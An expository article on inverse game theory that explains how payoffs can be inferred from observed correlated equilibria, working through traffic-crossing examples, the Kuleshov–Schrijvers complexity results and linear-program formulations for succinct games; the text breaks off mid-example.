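# Inverse game theory and the Kuleshov–Schrijvers hardness result: recovering payoffs from correlated equilibria

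## Games, correlated equilibrium and the inverse question

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends partly on what others do. Game theorists usually start from what each person wants and work out how they will behave. In inverse game theory, an observer starts from people's behaviour, assumes it makes sense for them, and asks what they could have wanted. Economists had asked versions of this question for decades, mostly about shoppers, and computer scientists had studied it for a few special kinds of game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, studied it for games in general and asked how much computation an answer needs. Their answer depends on what the observer already knows about the game, a condition that later papers have tended to drop.

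### Two drivers at a crossing

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every joint action, which is a combination of one action per player. A payoff, or utility, is the number a player assigns to an outcome. Players prefer higher payoffs, and when the outcome is uncertain, they prefer a higher average payoff.

Roughgarden (2017) gives a small example in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. Two drivers reach a crossing from different roads at the same moment, and each can Stop or Go. In each cell, the first payoff belongs to the driver who picks the row.

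| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Go** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

A driver gets 0 for waiting, whatever the other does, and 1 for crossing while the other waits. If they crash, each gets −5.

Players can also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their own actions. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, randomizing is the only sensible way to play. A player who always picks rock will soon lose, while one who picks each option with probability 1/3 is equally likely to win, lose or draw against any opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player, with everyone randomizing independently, such that nobody could raise their expected payoff by switching alone. The crossing has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/6, which leaves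 the other driver indifferent because going has an expected payoff of 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 5 = 0, the same as stopping. Both drivers then average zero, and they crash in one of every 36 encounters on average.

Real crossings do better than that because they have traffic lights. Suppose the light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green, and each sees only their own signal. A driver with a green light can infer that the other has a red one, so going earns 1 and stopping earns 0. A driver with a red light can infer that the other is about to go, so going would mean a crash. Both do best by obeying, which earns them an average of 1/2 each and avoids all collisions. Independent coin flips could not produce this pattern, because two drivers who each went half the time would crash in a quarter of their encounters.

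The light is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974: a distribution over joint actions such that a player told only its own part never gains by doing something else. In the usual telling a trusted third party draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows, then privately recommends to each player its own part. Write p(a, s) for the probability that player i's part is action a while the others' parts are s, and u_i for player i's payoff. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every action a and every alternative b,

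Σ p(a, s) · u_i(a, s) ≥ Σ p(a, s) · u_i(b, s),

where both sums run over all the possible s. The left side counts what obedience earns on the occasions when the recommendation is a, and the right side counts what b would have earned on those same occasions. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players randomize independently. Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, so every such game has a correlated one too.

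Players can come close to a correlated equilibrium without a third party advising them. Roughgarden describes simple learning rules, due to Foster and Vohra and to Hart and Mas-Colell, under which players adjust to past play and their time-averaged play ends up close to a correlated equilibrium. This is a decent reason for an observer to start from correlated equilibrium, which includes Nash equilibrium as a special case and assumes less about the players.

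### From behaviour back to payoffs

The ordinary problem is to find the play from the payoff table, while the inverse problem is to find payoffs that rationalize a record of play, that is, make it an equilibrium. For example, a record might show that the first driver went and the second stopped in half the encounters, and the reverse in the other half. Roughgarden's table rationalizes this record. So does a table in which a crash has a payoff of −500, because drivers who obey the light never crash, and the record therefore doesn't show how much they would mind crashing. The inverse problem thus tends to have more than one solution, and the inequality above defines the set of solutions when p is treated as data and the payoffs as unknowns.

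Kuleshov and Schrijvers list experimenters first among the people who want such answers. A social scientist who models a group of subjects as players of a certain game can check whether any payoffs would make the observed play an equilibrium. If none would, something in the model is wrong. The check is useful only if trivial payoffs are excluded, because players who get the same payoff from every outcome never gain by deviating, so any play would pass. If some payoffs do fit, the experimenter can use them to predict what the subjects will do next.

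Someone running an auction could adjust its rules after learning what the bidders value, and Kuleshov and Schrijvers cite work by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos that infers bidders' values in online advertising auctions. A newer concern is that automated pricing systems can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests auditing these systems by inferring the objectives behind their responses to competitors.

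In another example, Kuleshov and Schrijvers imagine drivers who cross the same road network every day, with some roads closed on some days. The routes they take give information about how much delay matters to them, which would be useful to a planner setting a toll. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inverse Game Theory*, ran numerical experiments on traffic networks and price competition between firms.

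Inverse game theory is perhaps most urgently needed by defenders modelling attackers. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defender who tries different defences, watches how attackers respond, and wants to learn the attackers' goals in order to defend better. A shopping platform that sees what people buy at different prices is in a similar position, as is a policymaker watching markets react to an announcement.

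Two older lines of research address the same question for a single decision-maker. Economists use revealed preference theory to infer a buyer's tastes from the bundles of goods the buyer chooses. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the goal of an agent that acts over many steps, and engineers have used it to build helicopter autopilots. Having several players adds a complication, because what counts as a good action for one depends on what the others are doing.

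### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and linear programs

The crossing has four joint actions. With thirty drivers who can each stop or go, there are 2^30 joint actions, a little over a billion. This exponential growth is why computational complexity matters for the inverse question.

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a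 finished one takes seconds.

The standard hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, and each clause offers three options, every one of them a variable or the negation of a variable. An example with two clauses is

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w).

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting y and z to true works. When there are hundreds of variables and satisfying one clause can make others harder to satisfy, finding such an assignment can be very difficult, although checking one is still trivial.

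A reduction from 3-SAT shows that a new problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. It is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any 3-SAT formula into an instance of the new problem, so that solving the instance determines whether the formula is satisfiable. Every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT, so a problem with such a reduction is NP-hard, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks whether P equals NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

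NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Fortnow notes that even if P and NP differ, practical solvers could continue to work well on the formulas people care about. NP-hardness also no longer implies exponential time. Researchers long used the working hypothesis that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved this with an algorithm whose running time Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives as roughly 2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)), which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. A reduction from 3-SAT therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P and NP differ, but by itself it doesn't rule out anything slower.

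Linear programming sits on the easy side of the line. A linear program asks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and, among those, for the ones that make some linear total as large (or as small) as possible. Algorithms solve it in time polynomial in the size of the list. Finding a correlated equilibrium from a payoff table is a problem of this type. At the crossing the unknowns are the four probabilities, which must be non-negative and add up to one. The driver who picks the row obeys both recommendations if

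p(Go, Stop) ≥ 5 · p(Go, Go) and 5 · p(Stop, Go) ≥ p(Stop, Stop),

and the other driver contributes the mirror image of these conditions. The traffic light satisfies them with room to spare. The equilibrium in which each driver goes one time in six satisfies all of them too, with exact equality.

A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomize independently, which makes each joint probability a product of unknowns, so the constraints are no longer linear. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium, even in general two-player games, and Roughgarden presents the evidence that none exists. Correlated equilibria can also be hard to compute in some games. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that in polytope games, where each player chooses from a geometric region with flat sides, computing even an approximate correlated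 equilibrium is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

### What Kuleshov and Schrijvers proved

A full payoff table for thirty drivers would need a billion entries per driver. Most games in the literature have a shorter description. In a graphical game, for instance, a graph links the players, and each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. If a player and its three neighbours have two actions each, that player's payoffs take 2^4 = 16 numbers, however many other players there are. A succinct game is one like this, in which few parameters determine the payoffs although there are exponentially many joint actions. Its structure is the rule that determines which parameters enter a player's payoff at each joint action, which the graph supplies in a graphical game.

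Kuleshov and Schrijvers presented their work at the WINE conference in Amsterdam in December 2015 and issued a full version in February 2016. A polynomial-time algorithm based on linear programming can find payoffs consistent with a given correlated equilibrium when the observer knows the game's structure. It works for graphical games, congestion games and most other commonly studied succinct games. The problem becomes NP-hard when the observer must also choose the structure of each game from a list of candidates.

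The positive result also covers Nash equilibria, so finding payoffs that rationalize a given Nash equilibrium is easy, even though computing a Nash equilibrium is hard. The requirement that players randomize independently makes computation difficult when the probabilities are unknown, but it adds no difficulty when they are given as data.

The hardness proof constructs graphical games in which the observer must infer which players are connected. The same instances become easy if the observer is given the correct graphs, even though the payoffs are still unknown, so the hardness comes from not knowing the graph.

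Later papers often reduce this to the claim that recovering utilities is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues write that computing utilities from correlated equilibria is NP-hard "unless the game is known to have special structures". This includes the condition but makes known structure sound like an exception, when the positive result covers most of the succinct games in the literature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) is even less precise, citing Wu and colleagues when it lists "computational intractability" among the problems of approaches based on Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) more faithfully describes the 2015 work as finding rationalizing utilities through linear or convex programs under structural restrictions.

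The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to attempt the computation. A toll planner who has the road map and assumes that delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it already knows the structure, so the planner's problem is one of the easy ones. A planner who had read only the short form of the theorem might give up on it.

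## How observed play restricts the payoffs

Whether the structure is known or not, the inverse computation starts from the condition that defines a correlated equilibrium. With everything moved to one side, the condition for player i, action a and alternative b is

Σ p(a, s) · [u_i(a, s) − u_i(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' joint actions s. The expression multiplies probabilities by payoffs and never multiplies two payoffs together, so once the observer knows p, each such inequality is linear in the unknown payoffs. Ratliff, Bestick and colleagues (2013), in *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings*, had already used this fact to compute payoff parameters with a linear program.

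### A cone of payoffs

A player has one payoff for each joint action, and these numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Each inequality restricts the point to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The points that satisfy every inequality form a convex cone, so any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is any weighted average of two solutions. Each inequality contains only one player's payoffs, so every player has a separate cone and the observer can deal with the players one at a time.

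A player with d actions contributes d(d − 1) inequalities. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (2022) gives this count for the forward problem, where the same inequalities define a cone of probabilities. A game with thirty drivers who can each stop or go has only 60 inequalities, but each one sums over the 2^29 joint actions of the other drivers, more than half a billion terms.

The payoffs consistent with the observed play form a convex cone even when that play is a Nash equilibrium, although the Nash equilibria of a game need not form a convex set. The crossing has three separate Nash equilibria, and an even mixture of the two in which one driver always goes is the traffic light, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) make the same observation in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*.

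Kuleshov and Schrijvers write the inequality in matrix form as

pᵀ C_ijk u_i ≥ 0.

Here p and u_i are columns with one entry per joint action. C_ijk is a square matrix that compares player i's recommended action a_j with the alternative a_k. In the row for a joint action (a_j, s), it has 1 in the column for (a_j, s) and −1 in the column for (a_k, s). All its other entries are 0. For the driver who picks the row at the crossing, with Go recommended and Stop as the alternative, the matrix is

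| | Stop, Stop | Stop, Go | Go, Stop | Go, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop, Stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stop, Go** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Go, Stop** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Go, Go** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Left-multiplying by pᵀ gives the coefficients of the four unknown payoffs: −p(Go, Stop), −p(Go, Go), p(Go, Stop) and p(Go, Go). (The entries Kuleshov and Schrijvers print for C_ijk don't reproduce the inequality, apparently because of a misprint. Their algorithm uses the inequality itself, so it isn't affected.) In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) had used the same expression with the sign reversed and called it expected regret, the average amount a player would gain by switching.

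### The crossing in reverse

For the driver who picks the row, the four payoffs matter only through two differences. Let D_S be the gain from Go over Stop when the other driver stops, and D_G the same gain when the other driver goes. In Roughgarden's table D_S is 1 and D_G is −5. An observer who doesn't have the table knows only that

p(Go, Stop) · D_S + p(Go, Go) · D_G ≥ 0,

because the driver goes when told to go, and that

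p(Stop, Stop) · D_S + p(Stop, Go) · D_G ≤ 0,

because the driver stops when told to stop.

Suppose the light picks (Go, Stop) and (Stop, Go) with probability 1/2 each. The inequalities reduce to D_S ≥ 0 and D_G ≤ 0, meaning that the driver doesn't lose by going when the way is clear and doesn't gain by driving into another car. Most people would assume this without any data. The inequalities don't limit the size of D_S or D_G, so a D_G of −0.01 fits the observed play as well as one of −500.

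A light that sometimes shows red to both drivers restricts the payoffs further. Suppose it picks (Go, Stop), (Stop, Go) and (Stop, Stop) with probability 1/3 each. A green light still implies D_S ≥ 0, but a driver who sees red now faces another driver who is equally likely to go or stop. Running the light would gain (D_S + D_G)/2 on average, so a driver who waits must have D_S + D_G ≤ 0, meaning that the loss from going into a collision is at least as large as the gain from a clear crossing. A driver with D_S = 1 and D_G = −0.5 would obey the ordinary light but run this one.

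More time on all-red would tighten the bound. If both drivers see red with probability q, and the light splits the remaining probability equally between them, then for a driver with D_S > 0 obedience implies

−D_G / D_S ≥ 2q / (1 − q).

The right side reaches 5, the true ratio in Roughgarden's table, when q is 5/7. An upper bound on the ratio is harder to get because it would have to come from the inequality for Go, which contains D_G only if drivers sometimes crash.

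They do sometimes crash in the equilibrium where each driver independently goes one time in six. There the inequality for Go becomes 5 · D_S + D_G ≥ 0 and the inequality for Stop becomes 5 · D_S + D_G ≤ 0, so D_G must equal −5 · D_S. This fixes the ratio but not the signs. A driver with D_S = −1 and D_G = 5, who prefers to wait at an empty crossing and to go when another car is coming, is also indifferent between going and stopping at those odds, and so fits the record too. The observer could rule out this driver by also watching the same people at a traffic light, because the inequalities from both records apply to the same payoffs.

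| Record of play | What it implies for the driver who picks the row | Region of the (D_S, D_G) plane |
|---|---|---|
| This driver always goes, the other always stops | D_S ≥ 0 | Half the plane |
| Ordinary light | D_S ≥ 0, D_G ≤ 0 | A quarter |
| Light with an all-red phase, 1/3 each | D_S ≥ 0, D_S + D_G ≤ 0 | An eighth |
| Each goes independently with probability 1/6 | D_G = −5 · D_S | A line |

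### What no record of play can reveal

The inequalities contain only differences in payoff between a player's own actions, with the other players' actions held fixed. Adding an amount that depends only on the other players' actions to a player's payoffs leaves these differences unchanged. Multiplying all the player's payoffs by a positive factor multiplies the differences by the same factor, so the inequalities still hold. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) use this argument in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* to prove that neither change affects a game's correlated equilibria.

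Suppose the driver who picks the row gets an extra 10 whenever the other driver stops. The payoff for (Stop, Stop) rises from 0 to 10 and the payoff for (Go, Stop) from 1 to 11, so D_S is still 1. This driver now strongly prefers that the other stop, even while waiting, but can't act on this preference. No record of play, however long and whatever the light did, could distinguish this driver from the one in Roughgarden's table. An observer can therefore learn what drivers would do without learning how much they would benefit if others behaved differently. This is a problem for a planner who wants to know whether a new rule would make people better off. The planner also can't compare the strength of two drivers' preferences, because each driver's payoffs have their own arbitrary scale. To learn more, the planner has to assume something about the payoffs or collect other data.

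Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves a converse for rules that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff alone, where the function may differ between players and between joint actions. If such a rule preserves the set of Nash equilibria in every game, it must multiply each player's payoffs by a positive constant and add a shift that depends only on the other players' actions. The result also holds for correlated equilibria, because a rule that preserves all of them preserves the Nash equilibria among them. No record of play can rule out these rescalings and shifts, and a particular record usually fails to rule out many other changes as well, as in the ordinary traffic light example.

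The shifts alone remove one recoverable dimension from a player's payoffs for each combination of the others' actions. For the driver at the crossing, this reduces four payoffs to D_S and D_G. Ignoring scale then leaves only the direction of the point (D_S, D_G), which is a single angle. Marris and colleagues use this to describe any non-trivial game with two players and two actions each by two angles instead of eight payoffs. With thirty drivers, the shifts remove 2^29 of each driver's 2^30 dimensions, so half of them cannot be recovered from any observed play.

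Estimating even one ratio per driver can take a lot of data. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, simulated encounters in a game where two drivers choose Go or Wait, using known payoffs built from two weights per driver. Their estimator relies on the fact that, once the signs of the payoff differences are known, the correlated equilibria depend only on such ratios. Its average error in the weights fell from 0.133 with 500 encounters to 0.084 with 2,000. The true weights lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so the error was still sizeable, even though the game was tiny and the players were following a correlated equilibrium.

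Knowing the players' earnings would restrict the payoffs more than observing further play. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) considers an observer who follows two firms' actions and learns their quarterly revenue. A player's average payoff in an equilibrium is a linear function of that player's unknown payoffs, with the equilibrium's probabilities as coefficients. At the crossing, four linearly independent equilibria with known average payoffs would therefore determine all four of a driver's payoffs, including the shifts and the scale.

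### Trivial payoffs and the normalization

Every cone of payoffs includes its tip, where D_S and D_G are both zero. There, each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the payoffs fit any observed play. A driver's payoffs are at the tip if they are all equal, or if the driver gets 10 when the other driver stops and 0 when the other driver goes. Marris and colleagues call payoffs trivial if they depend only on the others' actions. This difficulty recurs in the literature. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* notes that the zero payoff matrix fits any equilibrium, and Goktas and colleagues list it among the "spurious solutions" of the inverse problem.

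Kuleshov and Schrijvers first try to exclude such solutions by requiring each player's parameters to sum to 1. This rules out setting every parameter to zero and also appears to fix the scale, since doubling the parameters would double their sum.

The requirement does little in graphical games because constant payoffs satisfy it, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers acknowledge. Each joint action selects exactly one of a player's d parameters, so if every parameter equals 1/d, they sum to 1 and every outcome has the same payoff. At the crossing, this means a payoff of 1/4 in every cell.

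The requirement doesn't fix the scale in these games either. The row driver's payoffs in Roughgarden's table sum to −4. Adding 5/4 to each brings the sum to 1 without changing D_S or D_G, and a suitable constant would do the same for any other payoffs. So the normalization rules out no point in the (D_S, D_G) cone, not even the tip. The requirement has more effect in a congestion game, where a player's cost is the sum of the delays on several roads. Equal parameters there can still produce unequal payoffs, because a route with three roads has a longer total delay than a route with one.

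Maximizing entropy does not rule out constant payoffs in graphical games, although Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest it for that purpose. They propose requiring non-negative parameters and choosing the ones with maximum entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread. When the parameters sum to 1, entropy is highest if they are all equal, and equal parameters give constant payoffs. Rules of this kind are better suited to choosing among the payoffs that remain after the trivial ones have been excluded.

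What removes the trivial ones is the non-indifference condition, which Kuleshov and Schrijvers introduce for their hardness proof. It requires that, for each player i, there are two actions a and b and some joint action s of the others with

u_i(a, s) ≠ u_i(b, s).

This excludes exactly the payoffs that Marris and colleagues call trivial. At the crossing, it removes the tip of the cone and nothing else.

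### Handling "not equal" with linear programs

A linear program can't require two quantities to differ, because its solutions always form a convex set. On the line from the one-in-six equilibrium, the points (1, −5) and (−1, 5) both satisfy the non-indifference condition. A linear program that allows both must also allow their midpoint, (0, 0), which violates the condition.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers write that a small number of extra constraints can enforce the condition. Within one program that can't be quite right, because all the constraints in a program must hold together, while non-indifference needs only one of several differences to be nonzero. Solving several programs gets around this. The observer picks two actions a and b and a joint action s of the others, replaces the sum-to-1 requirement with

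u_i(a, s) − u_i(b, s) ≥ 1,

and solves. A second program uses ≤ −1 instead, to cover the opposite sign. The number 1 excludes nothing of interest, since the observer can scale up any nonzero difference until it is at least that large. If one of the programs has a solution, that solution satisfies the non-indifference condition. If none does after the observer has tried every pair of actions with every s, only trivial payoffs fit.

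At the crossing, each driver has four programs, each of which adds one of the constraints D_S ≥ 1, D_S ≤ −1, D_G ≥ 1 or D_G ≤ −1 to the inequalities from the record. For the light with an all-red phase, the program with D_S ≥ 1 has the solution D_S = 1, D_G = −1, so the observer doesn't need to solve the other three. In a graphical game where everyone has two actions, a player with three neighbours needs at most 16 programs (one pair of actions × eight combinations of the neighbours' actions × two signs). Each player's payoffs have separate inequalities, so the total number of programs is the sum of the players' numbers, not their product.

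The extra programs matter most when the model is wrong. Suppose that on some days exactly one driver goes, each equally often, and that on other days both go or both stop, equally often. If the same payoffs apply on all days, the first kind of day implies D_S ≥ 0 and D_G ≤ 0, and the second implies D_S ≤ 0 and D_G ≥ 0. Only D_S = D_G = 0 satisfies all four. A program with just the sum-to-1 requirement would return 1/4 for every outcome and appear to explain the drivers' behaviour. The four programs that require a difference would all fail, so the observer would know that the drivers either lack fixed preferences about stopping and going or do not play an equilibrium every day.

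## Finding payoffs when the structure is known

With n players who have t actions each, a full payoff table has tⁿ entries per player, the observed equilibrium consists of tⁿ probabilities, and each inequality sums over tⁿ⁻¹ joint actions of the other players. A linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its input, but here the input grows exponentially with n. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore need a short description of the payoffs, a short description of the equilibrium, and a way to compute the sums without adding every term.

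### Payoffs with few parameters

Most large games of practical interest have highly structured payoffs, as Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, point out, and this helps to explain why people can reason about such games at all. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give player i a list v_i of d parameters. Each joint action selects some of them, and the player's payoff is the sum of the selected ones. The outcome matrix O_i records the selection. It has a row for each joint action and a column for each parameter, with a 1 where the joint action selects the parameter and a 0 everywhere else, so that

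u_i = O_i v_i.

A game of this form is a linear succinct game. The matrix O_i is its structure, and the observer wants to find v_i.

Suppose two drivers cross the same bridge and then take either the north road or the south road. The delay on each stretch depends on how many drivers use it, and a driver's parameters are these delays with a minus sign. The first driver's outcome matrix is

| | North, 1 driver | North, 2 drivers | South, 1 driver | South, 2 drivers | Bridge, 2 drivers |
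|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North, North** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **North, South** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **South, North** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **South, South** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Describing four joint actions with five parameters saves nothing. With thirty drivers, though, each driver has only 61 parameters: thirty for each of the two roads and one for the bridge, because all thirty drivers always cross it. The matrix then has 2³⁰ rows, but a short rule generates them, so nobody has to write them out.

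### An equilibrium that fits in the input

Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the observed equilibrium to be a polynomial mixture of product distributions,

p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K.

In each component q_k, the players randomize independently. The weights w_k are positive and sum to 1 (the printed formula omits them), and K grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of players. To draw a joint action from p, a mediator picks a component according to the weights and then draws each player's action separately. A Nash equilibrium is a mixture with K = 1. The traffic light has K = 2, with half the weight on (Go, Stop) and half on (Stop, Go). For thirty drivers who can stop or go, a mixture of ten components takes 310 numbers: ten weights and 300 probabilities of going, one for each driver in each component.

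Papadimitriou and Roughgarden introduced this format in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* and proved that every game has at least one correlated equilibrium of this kind. For many succinct games, Jiang and Leyton-Brown later gave an algorithm that finds an even simpler one, which can be written as a list of polynomially many joint actions with a probability for each. Other correlated equilibria of the same game may have no short description. The polynomial-time guarantee is of little use for those, since just reading the data takes exponential time.

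In Inverse-Utility, the observer sees L games among the same n players. For each game, the observer knows the available actions, the outcome matrices and a correlated equilibrium. The structure may vary from game to game, as when a road closes for a day, but each player's parameters stay the same. The task is to find parameters that make every observed distribution a correlated equilibrium of its game, or to report that none exist.

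### The coefficients

The inequality for a player who receives recommendation a and considers b compares two expected payoffs. Suppose first that the other players randomize independently, and write π(o | a) for the probability that parameter o counts towards player i's payoff when i plays a. The expected payoff from a is then the sum of π(o | a) · v_i(o) over the d parameters, and the inequality becomes

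Σ [π(o | a) − π(o | b)] · v_i(o) ≥ 0.

The sum over all the other players' joint actions is now a sum over parameters. The differences in brackets are the coefficients of the linear program.

The bridge is equally likely to count toward the driver's delay whether the driver goes north or south, so its coefficient is zero. A planner can't learn anything from route choices about the delay on a stretch that every route includes, and needs other data to find out what a faster bridge would be worth.

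A mixture requires more care, because a recommendation tells the player something about which component the mediator picked. Write q_ki(a) for the probability that component k gives player i the recommendation a, and π_k for the probabilities under that component. The coefficient of v_i(o) is then

Σ w_k · q_ki(a) · [π_k(o | a) − π_k(o | b)],

where the sum runs over the K components.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers cancel the factor q_i(a) for a single product distribution, which is harmless, and then extend the result to mixtures in one sentence. Anyone who implements the method for mixtures has to put the factor back. In the traffic light example, the row driver is never told to go in the component (Stop, Go), so that component contributes nothing to the inequality for a green light, which reduces to D_S ≥ 0. Without the factor, both components would contribute equally, and the inequality would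 be D_S + D_G ≥ 0. The driver in Roughgarden's table, with D_S = 1 and D_G = −5, would violate it despite always obeying the light.

### The equilibrium summation property

The remaining task is to compute π(o | a). A game has the equilibrium summation property if an algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every parameter, action and product distribution.

Having few parameters doesn't guarantee the property. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (Dai, 2025) considers payoffs that depend on a logical formula, and a version of this idea gives a counterexample. Suppose each player sets one variable to true or false, and player i gets v if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so the outcome matrix has a single column. If the other players all randomize, π is positive for at least one of player i's two actions exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so computing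 π would solve 3-SAT.

The summation property is closely related to the polynomial expectation property, which Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use for computing equilibria. The polynomial expectation property requires a polynomial-time algorithm for a player's expected payoff when everyone randomizes independently. In a linear succinct game, the summation property implies the polynomial expectation property, because the expected payoff is a sum of the parameters weighted by the π's. The reverse also holds if the algorithm accepts any parameters, because when one parameter is 1, the rest are 0, and player i plays a, the expected payoff is the corresponding π(o | a).

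### The linear program

Once the observer has the coefficients, the program is

minimize f(v₁) + f(v₂) + … + f(v_n)

subject to

- c_iab · v_i ≥ 0 for every player i and every pair of actions a and b, in every observed game
- Σ v_i(o) = 1 for every player i.

Here c_iab is the list of coefficients for player i, recommendation a and alternative b. The observer uses the function f to choose among the parameters that fit, and can set f to zero if any of them will do. The second constraint often fails to exclude trivial payoffs, as the previous section explained, so the observer should replace it with the constraints that enforce non-indifference and solve a few programs instead of one.

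Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that f could be the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, to favour solutions in which most parameters are zero, but this doesn't work with the second constraint. When the parameters sum to 1, their absolute values also sum to 1 if none is negative, and to more than 1 otherwise. This f therefore favours non-negative parameters, regardless of how many are zero.

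The program is small. If each of thirty drivers has three neighbours in a graphical game, each driver's program has 16 unknowns and two inequalities per observed game, plus the normalization. The players' programs are separate unless the observer links them, for example by assuming that a given road takes every driver the same amount of time.

According to Lemma 4.2 of the paper, which sums this up, "the Inverse-game problem" is efficiently solvable whenever the summation property holds. "Inverse-game" must be a misprint for Inverse-Utility, because graphical games have the property and the next section contains a proof that Inverse-Game is NP-hard for them.

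### Which games qualify

Kuleshov and Schrijvers verify the property for most succinct games in the literature. In the table, n is the number of players, t the largest number of actions, k the number of a player's neighbours, E the number of roads or other resources, and M the number of machines.

| Class | What a parameter describes | Parameters per player | How to get π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical | One combination of own and neighbours' actions | At most t^(k+1) | Multiply the neighbours' probabilities |
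| Polymatrix | One pair of actions in a game against one other player | At most (n − 1)t² | Look up one probability |
| Hypergraphical | One combination of actions in one subgame | At most t^g for each subgame with g players | Multiply the subgame members' probabilities |
| Congestion | A resource with a given number of users | At most E · n | Count users with a recursion |
| Facility location, network design | The cost of one facility or link | E, after extra constraints | Count users with a recursion |
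| Scheduling | One player's job on one machine | M · n | Look up one probability |

In a graphical game, each joint action selects the one parameter that matches the combination o of actions taken by the player and its neighbours. If the player's own action in o is a, π(o | a) is the product of the probabilities of the neighbours' actions in o; otherwise it is zero. The other players' probabilities don't appear in the product because they sum to 1. The graph has to be sparse, since a player linked to everyone would again have tⁿ parameters.

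In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If a player plays a, their expected payoff includes the parameter for "I play a and player j plays b" multiplied by p_j(b), the probability that j plays b. In a game with thirty players and two actions each, every player has 116 parameters. Hypergraphical games allow more than two players in each subgame and include both polymatrix and graphical games as special cases.

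In a facility location game, players choose a facility and split its cost equally with the others who chose it. In a network design game, they choose paths through a network and split the cost of each link. Both are congestion games in which each of the L users of a resource with cost c pays c/L. The observer can impose this with the linear constraints L · v(e, L) = v(e, 1), which leave one free parameter per resource. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also let players pay for their distance to the facility. One more parameter per facility, counted whenever the player chooses that facility, would cover this.

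In a scheduling game, each player puts a job on a machine and waits for all the jobs on it. The parameter for player j's job on machine m affects player i when both choose m. So when i chooses m, π is 1 for i's own job and p_j(m) for any other player's job. The single probability p_j(m) is enough here, although Kuleshov and Schrijvers propose adapting their counting argument for congestion games. A job takes equally long whoever is waiting for it, so the observer adds constraints that make the corresponding parameters equal across players.

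### Counting the drivers on a road

Congestion games need a real calculation. The delay on a road when L drivers use it affects driver i if i takes the road and exactly L − 1 of the others do too. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of other drivers would take exponential time, but a recursion that adds one driver at a time is fast. Let x_j be the probability that driver j uses the road, and P_j(m) the probability that exactly m of the first j other drivers use it. Then P_0(0) = 1 and

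P_j(m) = (1 − x_j) · P_{j−1}(m) + x_j · P_{j−1}(m − 1).

If exactly m of the first j drivers are on the road, either driver j is off it and m earlier drivers are on it, or driver j is on it and m − 1 earlier drivers are. Suppose three other drivers use the road with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

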